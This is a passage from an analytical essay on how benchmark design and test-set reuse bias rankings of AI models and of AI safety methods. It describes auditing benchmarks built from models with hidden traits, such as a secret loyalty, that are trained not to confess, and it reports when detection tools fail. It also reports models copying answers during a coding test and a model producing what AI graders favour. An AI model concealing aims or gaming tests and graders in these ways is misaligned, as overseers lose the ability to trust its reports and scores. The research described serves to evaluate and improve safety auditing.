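Task choice arguably matters less than these examples suggest. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, so most reasonable suites should produce similar rankings. Several analyses support this. They compute a weighted sum of benchmark scores, called a component, or estimate a similar hidden factor, to account for as much of the variation between models as possible.

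In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), the first component explained nearly 80% of the variation among 77 base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions). In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used a more varied set of benchmarks, including computer use, video and hard mathematics, and the first component explained only about half of the variation. This figure is less certain because Epoch AI had to estimate many missing scores from similar models.

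Even if one factor explains half or three quarters of the variation in scores, benchmarks can still disagree about which models are better. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, two benchmarks with that correlation put almost a quarter of all pairs of models in opposite orders. Averaging several benchmarks in a suite reduces this disagreement. Suppose that one factor explains 75% of the variation on each benchmark and that the rest is unrelated across benchmarks. Two suites of nine benchmarks each, with none in common, would then disagree on only 9% of pairs.

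That calculation covers models of every level. Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates raises the correlations, because almost any benchmark will rank models from 2019 and 2025 in the same order. People choosing a model today compare recent ones. If the standard deviation of general ability among those models is only a third as large, its variance falls to a ninth, from 75 units to about 8, while the other 25 units stay the same. The general factor then explains only a quarter of the variation on each benchmark, and the two suites would rank about 23% of pairs in opposite orders.

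The argument therefore holds for large differences in ability. No plausible choice of tasks would put a model from 2023 ahead of the current leaders. The general factor is a much weaker guide to differences among the leaders, and most choices between models are among those leaders.

### What the general factor leaves out

In Epoch AI's data, most of the remaining variation looked like noise, but a second component was borderline statistically significant. Models with high values on this component were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

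All ten date from 2025 or earlier, so the pattern may not hold for today's models. But it shows how averaging can fail, because a suite made up mostly of computer-use tasks would have favoured Claude models of that period.

Studies also disagree about how many factors there are. Burnell and Hao (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three in the results of 29 models on 27 tasks: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. The *ADELE technical blog* sees these conflicts as a sign that the studies don't meet the conditions for factor analysis, such as having tests that cover most of the relevant abilities. Factor analysis can only find patterns among the chosen benchmarks.

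A dominant factor does not have to be a single underlying ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) predicts that the first component mainly reflects model size. Epoch AI contrasts two explanations. One deep ability may improve everything at once, or developers may have worked separately on many abilities over the same years because customers wanted all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, but the second explanation gives little reason to expect the same ranking of models on tasks that no developer has worked on.

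ARC-AGI-3 offers a small test, because its interactive games were new in March 2026. On the older puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores 82% and xAI's Grok 4.7 scores 61%. On ARC-AGI-3, Grok scores 10% and Inkling scores 3%. This is only one pair of models, and their set-ups may have differed.

### Favouring a whole class of systems

A suite can favour one class of systems even if it is neutral between similar models. General suites do this openly when they average over many tasks. Dehghani and colleagues observe that averaging favours well-rounded models, and that one very poor result can ruin the overall score of a model that is excellent at something else. Averaging is reasonable for choosing a general assistant, but it is a poor way to choose a system for a single job, where a specialised model may be best.

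Automatic scoring also limits which tasks suites include, though less visibly. The BIG-Bench Hard data that Luo, Jiang and colleagues analysed contain about 7.8 million answers, far more than people could mark. Suites therefore rely heavily on tasks with answers that software can check, such as a multiple-choice option, a number or a program that passes its tests. Tasks such as giving tactful advice, or noticing and asking about an unclear request, are much harder to score and more likely to be left out.

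Developers need checkable answers for training as well. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions and learns from those that earn a reward. Rewards are easiest to provide when software can check the answer, so tasks with checkable answers are convenient for both training and testing. Models trained heavily in this way may fit the whole suite, much as rules that buy losers fitted most of the standard price series.

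In an invented example, system A scores 80 on checkable tasks and 50 on others, while system B scores 72 and 62. A suite with only checkable tasks puts A ahead by eight points. If such tasks make up 40% of what users do, B is the better choice, with a weighted average of 66 to A's 62. Adding more checkable tasks or reweighting them would not reveal this reversal.

The size of this effect is unclear, because measuring it directly would require reliable scores on the tasks that suites leave out. Mowshowitz's account of GPT-6.2 Astra is consistent with such an effect. He says the model solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted, and that feedback has been mostly negative despite its record scores. These are impressions from one commentator and the users he follows. ARC Prize similarly notes that the games in its own test have fixed rules and goals and don't capture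 the open-endedness of the real world.

Other scoring methods allow more kinds of task but have their own biases. Votes on Chatbot Arena favour the answers its visitors like. Suites can also use an AI model as the judge, but Mowshowitz finds that Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user meant.

At least one pressure in AI evaluation works against the leading systems. Two papers that added price series to the portfolio collection also presented rules that did well on them. Epoch AI, by contrast, suspects that AI benchmarks attract attention when the top models do badly, which would give designers a reason to look for tasks that current models fail. Keeping only the questions that one model gets wrong puts that model at a disadvantage against equally able rivals that get different questions wrong.

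## What happens to AI rankings on fresh test sets

Fresh test questions can show whether a model's rank depends on the particular questions researchers used before. How much they show depends on how different the new questions are from the old ones.

| Fresh data | What is new | What can still favour one model |
|---|---|---|
| New sample, same recipe | The individual questions | Anything the recipe builds into both samples |
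| Same task, new source | The questions and where they come from | Anything the two sources share |
| Questions about the future | Even the answers, which nobody knows yet | The kinds of question the organisers choose |

### Image benchmarks rebuilt from the original recipe

The rebuilt test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are the classic example of a new sample collected by the original method. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new images from the original sources. For ImageNet, they used only Flickr photographs uploaded at about the same time as the old ones. They hired crowdworkers to check the labels, using instructions close to the originals. The new ImageNet test set had 10,000 images, enough to measure a model's accuracy to within about one percentage point.

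Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and mostly by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The order of the models hardly changed, as these ImageNet results show.

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
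| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

The changes at the top of the ranking mean little, because PNASNet and NASNet were practically tied on both test sets. Weaker models tended to fall further, especially on CIFAR-10, where the best model lost 2.9 points and an older method based on random features lost 12.5. As a result, a one-point lead on the original images grew to about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet images and 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images.

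This is strong evidence against test-set reuse as the cause of the drop. Later models came after more years of tuning against the same images, so reuse should have inflated their scores the most, and their leads should have shrunk on the new test set. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out reuse that inflated every model's score equally, but that would not affect the ranking.

They think the new images were a little harder. To test how much this could matter, they built three versions of the ImageNet test set from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs. The versions differed in how many crowdworkers had picked each image as an example of its class.

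| Average share of workers who picked an image | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 73% | −11.8 points |
| 85% | −3.2 points |
| 93% | +2.1 points |

A small difference in how people choose the images can thus move the average score by 14 points.

### Why the order can survive a large drop

Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. Each AI model has a skill s and each image has a difficulty τ. The chance of a correct answer is Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. If the difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the model's accuracy on the whole test set is

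accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(1 + σ²))

Harder images raise μ and lower every model's accuracy. But on any one test set, μ and σ are the same for all models, so a model with higher skill always has higher accuracy. The next table shows two invented models with σ = 1.

| | Skill 2 | Skill 1 | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difficulty 0 | 92.1% | 76.0% | 16.1 points |
| Average difficulty 0.5 | 85.6% | 63.8% | 21.8 points |

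The better model loses about 7 points and the weaker one about 12. Most images are well within the better model's ability, so a small increase in difficulty turns fewer of its right answers into wrong ones. The order therefore stays the same and the better model's lead grows, which matches both findings. Recht and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation.

The ranking stays the same here because one number describes each model. If each of two models does better than the other on some images, changing the mix of images can reverse their ranking.

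### Hidden test sets and new school mathematics

Recht and colleagues could not completely separate the effect of reuse from that of slightly different images. Competitions on the data science platform Kaggle avoid much of this problem. Entrants repeatedly submit predictions and see their place in a public ranking based on one test set. The organisers determine the final ranking with a separate test set that they use only once. When they split the data at random, the two sets differ only by chance.

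In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the public and final rankings of more than 100 competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. But a competition usually lasts only months, which gives entrants less time to overfit to a test set than a decade of research does.

With language models, contamination is an additional risk. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested for it in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They used GSM1k, 1,205 new problems modelled on GSM8k, a popular test of school mathematics. People wrote all the problems without help from AI. The team matched them to GSM8k in number of steps and size of answers, and kept them private.

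The GSM1k problems closely matched those in GSM8k. When people saw four GSM8k problems and one from GSM1k, they spotted the GSM1k problem 22% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8k problems and 4.4 GSM1k problems, so harder questions don't explain why some models did worse on GSM1k.

The largest drops were about eight percentage points. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on the new problems at almost every size, as did several little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard. The leading models of the time, including GPT, Gemini and Claude, showed almost no drop, and some Claude models did slightly better on GSM1k. With about 1,200 questions in each test, chance alone can produce a gap of two or three points, so a single model's drop is informative only if it is larger than that.

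These models' scores didn't fall by similar amounts, as the image models' scores had, so their ranking was less secure. A model that leads another by five points ends up three points behind if it loses eight points and the other loses none. But a model can still be useful after its score drops. Phi-2 lost six points and still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a Llama 2 model over 25 times its size.

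Memorisation seems to explain only part of the drops. Zhang and colleagues measured how readily each model could generate the GSM8k test questions, which suggests how familiar it was with them. This measure had a rank correlation of only 0.36 with the size of the drop. One of the models whose scores fell most showed little sign of having seen the questions. Its developers may have trained it on similar material, or chosen the final version based on its GSM8k score.

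Familiarity with the test problems didn't always cause a drop in scores on fresh ones either. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, yet it seems unlikely that the company protected only its largest model from contamination. Zhang and colleagues therefore lean towards the view that a sufficiently capable model learns to solve such problems even if it has seen some of the answers.

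### What a new sample from the same recipe can't reveal

A new sample removes an advantage due to reuse or contamination but leaves one due to dataset-method fit. Suppose method A is generally three points worse than method B, but the recipe for building the test set favours A by nine points and memorised answers add another four. A then leads by ten points on the original test. On a new sample built from the same recipe, its lead shrinks to six because the memorised answers no longer help. A researcher would conclude that A is better, although it would trail by three points on an average dataset.

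The optimisation algorithms that drift to the centre would pass such a test easily, because they would do just as well on a hundred new functions if every minimum were still at zero. Kůdela exposed the flaw by moving the minima away from zero.

Shirali and Hardt, in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, recreated ImageNet by searching for captions that matched each class, without using the images to choose. Models trained on ImageNet did significantly worse on the new version. People who choose images by looking at them tend to keep typical examples, whereas a caption reveals too little about an image to show whether it is typical. Recht and colleagues also had workers look at the images when choosing them, so their new test set probably inherited the preference for typical ones. In this case the preference did not distort the ranking much. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology*,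 the order of the models remained stable even though their scores dropped a lot.

Later price series cover a different period and often different stocks, so they can reveal that a rule is fitted to the original data when a new sample built the same way would not reveal it. But a rule can fail on later series for several reasons, as the portfolio results showed.

### New images and new training

A better test of fit to a dataset keeps the task but changes the source of the data. ImageNot, the dataset on which the main image-model designs kept their ranking, matches ImageNet in size, with 1,000 classes and 1,000 images in each. None of its classes are in ImageNet, and software chose its images from the web by their captions, without human checks. The two datasets look so different that a program could tell which one an image came from 97% of the time.

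*ImageNot* trained nine designs from scratch on the new data, whereas Recht and colleagues tested models trained on the old data. AlexNet, the weakest design, reached about 40% accuracy, compared with 57% on ImageNet. EfficientNet, the strongest, reached about 60%, compared with 85%. Its lead shrank from 28 points to about 20, but on both datasets it was roughly one and a half times as accurate as AlexNet. Across all nine designs, accuracy relative to AlexNet had a correlation of 0.99 between the two datasets.

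The experimenters knew which ranking they might expect, so they set limits on their tuning in advance. They gave every design the same tuning budget and widened the range of settings only if a model failed to train at all.

ImageNot is good evidence that ImageNet didn't favour the wrong designs, but it tests only milestone designs from a decade of progress, which are easier to rank than close competitors. The two datasets are also similar, since both are large collections of varied photographs from the web. An earlier study by Kornblith and colleagues found that results on ImageNet generally predicted results on other image datasets, but the exact ranking of models did not fully carry over to some smaller and older ones.

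### Rankings after equal preparation

In the ImageNot experiment, every design learned from the same images, whereas language models have usually been trained on very different data from one another. One developer may have trained its model on thousands of school mathematics problems while another concentrated on conversation. This can give the first model an advantage on a mathematics test even if its training data included none of the test questions.

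Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the ImageNot paper, and his colleagues found that models often rank quite differently on related tasks. They also found that training all models on the same practice examples for a task before testing them on it brings the rankings closer together, so they proposed evaluating models this way.

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) replaces the practice examples with reinforcement learning at test time, so the method also works on benchmarks without training data. Before this training, model rankings differed between GSM8K and MathQA, two tests of mathematical word problems. Afterwards the two rankings were much more similar. This suggests that part of the original disagreement came from familiarity with one kind of problem rather than differences in mathematical ability.

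A new test set built the same way as the original would not reveal this kind of advantage, because a model trained on GSM8K-style problems will also do well on new ones in the same style. In that sense, the training creates a dataset-method fit that carries over to every similar test.

Whether to remove this advantage depends on what the ranking is for. The ranking after equal preparation is useful to a company that plans to train a model for its own task, but the score without that preparation is more useful to someone who will use the model as it is, because the model's familiarity with common tasks is part of what they are getting. Closer agreement between two mathematics tests is also weak evidence of how the models would rank on legal work or programming.

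### The successors to SWE-bench Verified

A supposedly fresh coding benchmark can soon prove unreliable. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, partly because of the contamination described earlier. OpenAI's engineers also reviewed 138 of the 500 problems, all of which an older model had often failed to solve, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. For example, some tests required a specific function name that the task description never mentioned.

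That is 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could solve any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best model had already reached 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning included, from memory, the software version that introduced a setting the tests required but the task did not mention. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the rise in the best score over the previous six months. Differences of a few points between leading models could therefore come from how much of the material each was trained on.

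OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Its tasks were longer and more realistic, though they also came from the history of software projects, and OpenAI's own probes had found less contamination in them. But within eight months, the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation.

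The top score on SWE-bench Pro, 80.3%, was suspiciously high for a test with so many broken tasks. OpenAI's AI-assisted review found 200 of them. About 30 had tests that were too lenient, so an incomplete solution could pass. The other 170 or so had tests that were too strict, or instructions that were incomplete or misleading. If no model could pass any of those 170, the highest possible score would be about 77%. Models must therefore have passed some of them, either by guessing the missing requirement or by knowing the original solution.

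According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied answers during the test from the projects' records of past changes. New questions can't prevent this if the test environment contains the answers.

These audits show that the scores were unreliable, but neither compares model rankings with and without the broken tasks. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that leaderboards publish a second score on any cleaner subset, which would make that comparison possible.

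### Problems published after training

Another approach is to record when each problem appeared and test each model on problems published after its training ended. The result is easier to interpret when two models have different training dates. For example, developers might train model B on material up to March and model A on material up to June.

| Problems published | A | B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
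| April to June | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| July to September | 57% | 57% | 0 points |

B could not have seen either group of problems but scored three points lower on the later ones, which suggests that they are harder. A scored 13 points lower, and the extra ten points suggest that it had benefited from seeing the earlier problems or discussions of them. A's drop alone would have exaggerated the contamination, and a comparison on only the earlier problems would have made A seem better than B.

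New problems are scarce when the task is difficult. First Proof tests AI on research-level mathematics and releases its problems in batches. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best model solved six or seven of the ten problems in the second batch. With only ten problems, a score of 65% has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Such a test can show that a model can do some research mathematics, but it can't reliably rank models of similar ability.

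### Questions about the future

No model can have memorised the outcome of an event that hasn't happened yet. On the forecasting site Metaculus, people and AI bots predict outcomes such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. A negative score means the bots did worse.

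| Season | Bot team's score per question against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a standard error of about three points, so the result is compatible with a lead of up to roughly six points for either side, but not with a gap as large as the one in 2025.

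The comparison also depends on which bots represent AI. A team of all 274 bots scored 12 points worse than the professionals. Using only the top ten bots makes sense for measuring the best systems, but some of them probably ranked that high partly by luck. In the individual ranking, professionals took the first four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

AI has also ranked close to the best human forecasters in other contests. On 20 August, a bot was leading the summer Metaculus Cup and AI systems held five of the top ten places (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). In July, the organisers of the benchmark ForecastBench announced that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*).

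These results are good evidence that the systems' ability extends beyond published tests, because memorised answers can't explain them. They don't show whether the ranking of models on older benchmarks holds, because a bot can beat another that uses a better model if its developer makes better choices about how it searches for news, which instructions it follows and how it combines several forecasts.

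Questions about the future can still suit some systems more than others. Contest questions need clear answers within months, which may favour bots that are good at finding recent news over those that would be better at long-range judgement. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets and include the current market price, so a system can do well by staying close to that price.

A forecasting season, like a new price series, takes its test data from events, and conditions may have changed since the last one. But developers can improve their bots between seasons, whereas Moon and colleagues ran older trading rules on later prices. The bots' gains since 2025 therefore reflect better systems, and don't show how the 2024 bots would do on 2026 questions.

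## Benchmarks for AI safety methods

Forecasting contests have a steady supply of new questions, but AI safety researchers often lack real test cases. To test whether a tool can detect a language model's hidden aim, they need models whose hidden aims they already know, and they usually have to make these models themselves. They therefore tend to compare safety methods on a few constructed test beds, much as portfolio researchers rely on six price series.

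Like the mean-reversion rules, many safety methods depend on a single assumption. One auditing tool described below works only if training has pushed a model's internal state in much the same direction whatever text the model reads. A general AI model's score depends less on any single assumption because it combines many skills.

Some teams introduce both a benchmark and a method that does well on it, as happened with several of the price series. For example, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for methods that control what models write about, and a new method of this kind.

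### Models with a hidden trait

To test auditing tools, researchers take an ordinary language model and train it further, or fine-tune it, on a narrow set of texts, such as 40,000 documents that state false facts about baking cakes. They then check whether the tool can identify what the model learned. Researchers call these fine-tuned models "model organisms", after the laboratory animals used in biology.

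Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that this kind of training leaves a trace that makes detection easy. They ran each model, before and after fine-tuning, on 10,000 web texts unrelated to the hidden trait. For each of the first five tokens (words or pieces of words), they calculated the average change in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads:

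δ = average of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before)

They then translated δ into words, and separately added a multiple of it to the model's activations as it generated text. For one cake model, the translation included "Culinary". With δ added, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with text about a cake-baking method.

The team asked an AI agent to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning in 33 such models. With access to these traces and at most five prompts, the agent identified the general purpose for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

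Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. Every training document is about the same subject, so the model can predict the documents better if its activations always represent that subject. When they undid the change along δ, the models became worse at predicting their fine-tuning texts, and two of the three models tested became better at predicting ordinary text. Broad fine-tuning, the kind that turns a raw model into a chat assistant, left little or no trace. A tool that succeeds on these test models could therefore fail on a model that picked up a bad aim during ordinary training.

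Mixing ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data largely removed the trace. Adding one web text for every ten documents weakened it substantially. With equal amounts of both, no agent's average grade exceeded 2 out of 5, the grade for naming only the general topic. But the models also learned the false facts less well, especially a small Llama model, so part of the drop may be because there was less to detect.

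### What newer test models changed

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, dealt with this problem by adjusting the training until nearly all versions of a test model showed the trait about equally often. They used seven training methods to build 61 models with three harmless traits, such as mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turns to the military. The performance of four auditing tools still depended strongly on the training method.

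In the most realistic method, the team worked the trait into the data for one stage of the model's original training. This often made the trait harder to detect than fine-tuning the model afterwards did. Training a fresh model on the answers of an existing test model usually made detection harder still. However, the training method that produced the easiest models to detect it in varied with the trait, the tool and the underlying model, so subtracting a fixed amount from older results would not correct them. All the models had only about a billion parameters, and the pattern may differ in larger ones.

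Researchers don't yet agree on how to make test models realistic. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible, while *How to train your model organism* (2026) advises against mixing in chat data. These recommendations may be compatible, since Minder and colleagues mixed in web text. The later paper studied medical models and found that its measures of realism correlated with how the models fared in audits, but didn't show that one caused the other.

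Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built varied training into their benchmark, *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of a large Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden traits, such as a secret loyalty to a country. They implanted each trait in some models with documents that describe it and in others with example conversations that display it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, one of which worked better than the other.

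An AI agent that could only chat with the models found the trait in 35.5% of its attempts. The best extra tool, which has a second AI model write many varied openings for the test model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 87% and 83% of attempts on the two groups of models trained on documents, which implies an average of about 31% on the two groups trained on conversations.

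The benefit of tools that look inside the model also depended on where the trait came from. Among models with the weaker training against confession, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the trait came from documents, but left it at about 34% when it came from conversations. A benchmark containing only the document-trained models would have made these tools look generally helpful.

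Some of this difference may come from tuning, because Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models. Those 12 all had the weaker training against confession. The results also don't directly test the method of Minder and colleagues, since none of the tools compared a model with its earlier version.

### Removing knowledge from models

Unlearning means removing particular knowledge from a trained model, such as private details or information useful for making weapons. The ideal check is to compare the result with a model retrained without the unwanted data, but retraining a large model takes too much computation. Researchers instead ask "forget" questions, which the model should no longer be able to answer, and "retain" questions, which it should still answer correctly.

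Thaker, Hu and colleagues (*Position*, 2024) surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% used this design. Almost half used at least one of the same five benchmarks. The researchers then made small changes to the most popular benchmarks, without the elaborate tricks attackers use to extract information.

One of these benchmarks, TOFU, has 4,000 questions, each about a single invented author. Thaker and colleagues asked about two authors at once, one whom the model should have forgotten and one whom it should remember. A method that trains the model to prefer refusals tended to refuse both questions. ECO, which uses a classifier to recognise forbidden questions, also often refused both, but in one example it answered both, revealing information about the forgotten author. A third method, gradient ascent, scored lower on single questions about authors the model should remember,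 but its score hardly changed when the questions came in pairs. The best method may therefore depend on whether users ask about one author at a time.

The other test used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Thaker and colleagues took harmless questions from a general knowledge test and replaced one wrong option in each with "SARS-CoV-2". The change shouldn't matter to anyone who knows the right answer, and the original model's accuracy generally rose. But after treatment with RMU, a method proposed by WMDP's designers, the model's accuracy fell by 28 percentage points, to little better than guessing. The treatment had apparently trained the model to fail whenever certain words appeared.

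A method can even score well on an unlearning benchmark without removing any information from the model. Every TOFU item contains the author's full name in the question or the answer. Thaker and colleagues wrote a filter that searches for the forbidden names and replaces any matching answer with a refusal. It blocked at least 99.7% of the forget questions and none of the retain questions. The filter would also work on new TOFU questions written to the same pattern, but it might fail on a question that identifies an author only by a book title.

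ECO's result on WMDP had a different cause. An early version trained its classifier on the benchmark's questions instead of the documents supplied for training. The testing software put a line naming the subject before each question, and the word "college" appeared in the names of many harmless subjects but no dangerous ones. When Thaker and colleagues removed that line, the classifier's accuracy fell to 37%, worse than guessing. This is an extreme form of test-set reuse, whereas the paired questions showed a mismatch between the methods and realistic use.

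These experiments show that a high score on such a benchmark is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. They covered too few unlearning methods to show which is best.

### Sparse autoencoders on AxBench

A sparse autoencoder breaks down a model's activations into a small number of active features, drawn from a list of many thousands. Ideally each feature stands for one concept, such as baseball. Researchers can use a feature to detect the concept in a text or to steer the model towards it, by adding a multiple of the feature's direction w to an activation h:

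new activation = h + αw

Wu and colleagues compared this with other methods on two Gemma models, using 500 concepts for each of four internal layers. An AI judge gave each steered answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, and any zero makes the overall score zero. For detection, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

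| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (asking the model in words) | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the team's own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen with examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
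| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

The team's own method did best among those that steer through activations, which fits the familiar pattern. But prompting steered better still, so the main finding did not favour the team's method.

The concepts came from a list of labels for autoencoder features. This probably hurt autoencoders rather than helped them, because software had written the labels and many were poor. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the feature, as their other methods did, most of the detection gap disappeared, but steering did not improve. Simple word counts did almost as well at detection, which suggests that the detection test requires little understanding.

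In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) replied that Wu and colleagues had used the wrong features. Some features mainly respond to the model's input, while others influence its output. Arad and colleagues amplified each feature once on a neutral prompt and dropped it if the words associated with it did not become more likely. The table shows steering scores for the larger Gemma model.

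| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Autoencoder, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder, rerun without the check | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Autoencoder, with the strictest check | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but that figure includes the unexplained difference between their rerun and the original. The check itself multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31. It also removed the concepts whose features failed, while the scores for competing methods still covered all the concepts. This is a dataset selection effect, since the remaining concepts may be easier for every method. The check is still useful because it needs no labelled data and shows in advance which features are worth trying.

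Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, instead improved the labels. They matched features to the tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the best matches. With the new labels, autoencoders steered almost as well as LoRA but still less well than prompting. Prompting also scored higher than it had with the old labels, so the new concepts were probably easier. Jørgensen and Hansen add that prompting is a hard baseline to beat, because developers train these models to follow instructions, and that steering can still help researchers check what a feature does.

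*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also supports the defenders' main point, that the choice of feature matters. It found that picking the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour isn't the best way to steer. On the evidence so far, better features narrow prompting's lead over autoencoders but don't reverse it. Autoencoders have also done poorly in the newer auditing tests. They provided little benefit on any group of models in AuditBench, and Szablewski and colleagues left them out of their main results because they found little valid signal.

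### Safety scores that track general capability

A safety benchmark can also favour whichever model is most capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens. They combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks into one capability score, a version of the general factor described earlier. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and the models' scores on each safety benchmark, with higher safety scores counted as safer.

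| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting harmful requests | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's view | −0.67 |
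| WMDP, biology | Lacking dangerous knowledge | −0.88 |

Two ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675, so TruthfulQA tracked capability more closely than a typical capability test did. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. A developer could improve its results on these by training a larger model and then present the gain as progress on safety.

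The scoring rule alone can determine whether a calibration benchmark also measures accuracy. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. On the same general knowledge questions, the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while the root mean square calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score adds the squared calibration error to a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate, so it rewards knowledge as well as calibration.

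A safety benchmark can correlate highly with capability and still be valid, because some safety properties may really improve as models become more capable. In that case, Ren and colleagues argue, safety researchers should concentrate on problems that larger models won't solve anyway. Random scores would also have a low correlation with capability, so a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good. The 26 models studied date from 2024 or earlier and vary widely in size, so the correlations could be quite different among today's leading models.

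Researchers can avoid much of the problem by testing safety methods on the same underlying model. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers keep to such conventions once a benchmark becomes popular. For example, the bias benchmark BBQ includes unambiguous questions as a control. Scores on these questions had a correlation of 0.77 with capability, but Google DeepMind still reported them as a measure of safety.

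## Ways to detect and reduce the bias

Using only a set of benchmark scores, Ren and colleagues found that some safety benchmarks mainly measure capability. Several other checks for biased benchmarks are about as easy to run, though each can miss some kinds of bias. Preventing the bias is harder, because researchers have to change which data they use and who runs the comparisons.

### Crude rules

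Researchers who suspect that a benchmark rewards one feature of its data can write a simple rule that uses only that feature and score it like any other method. If the simple rule comes close to the best methods, the benchmark is a poor test of anything else those methods can do. SMR and SMAR, which just buy the stock that has fallen furthest, did at least as well as much more complex rules on the standard price series.

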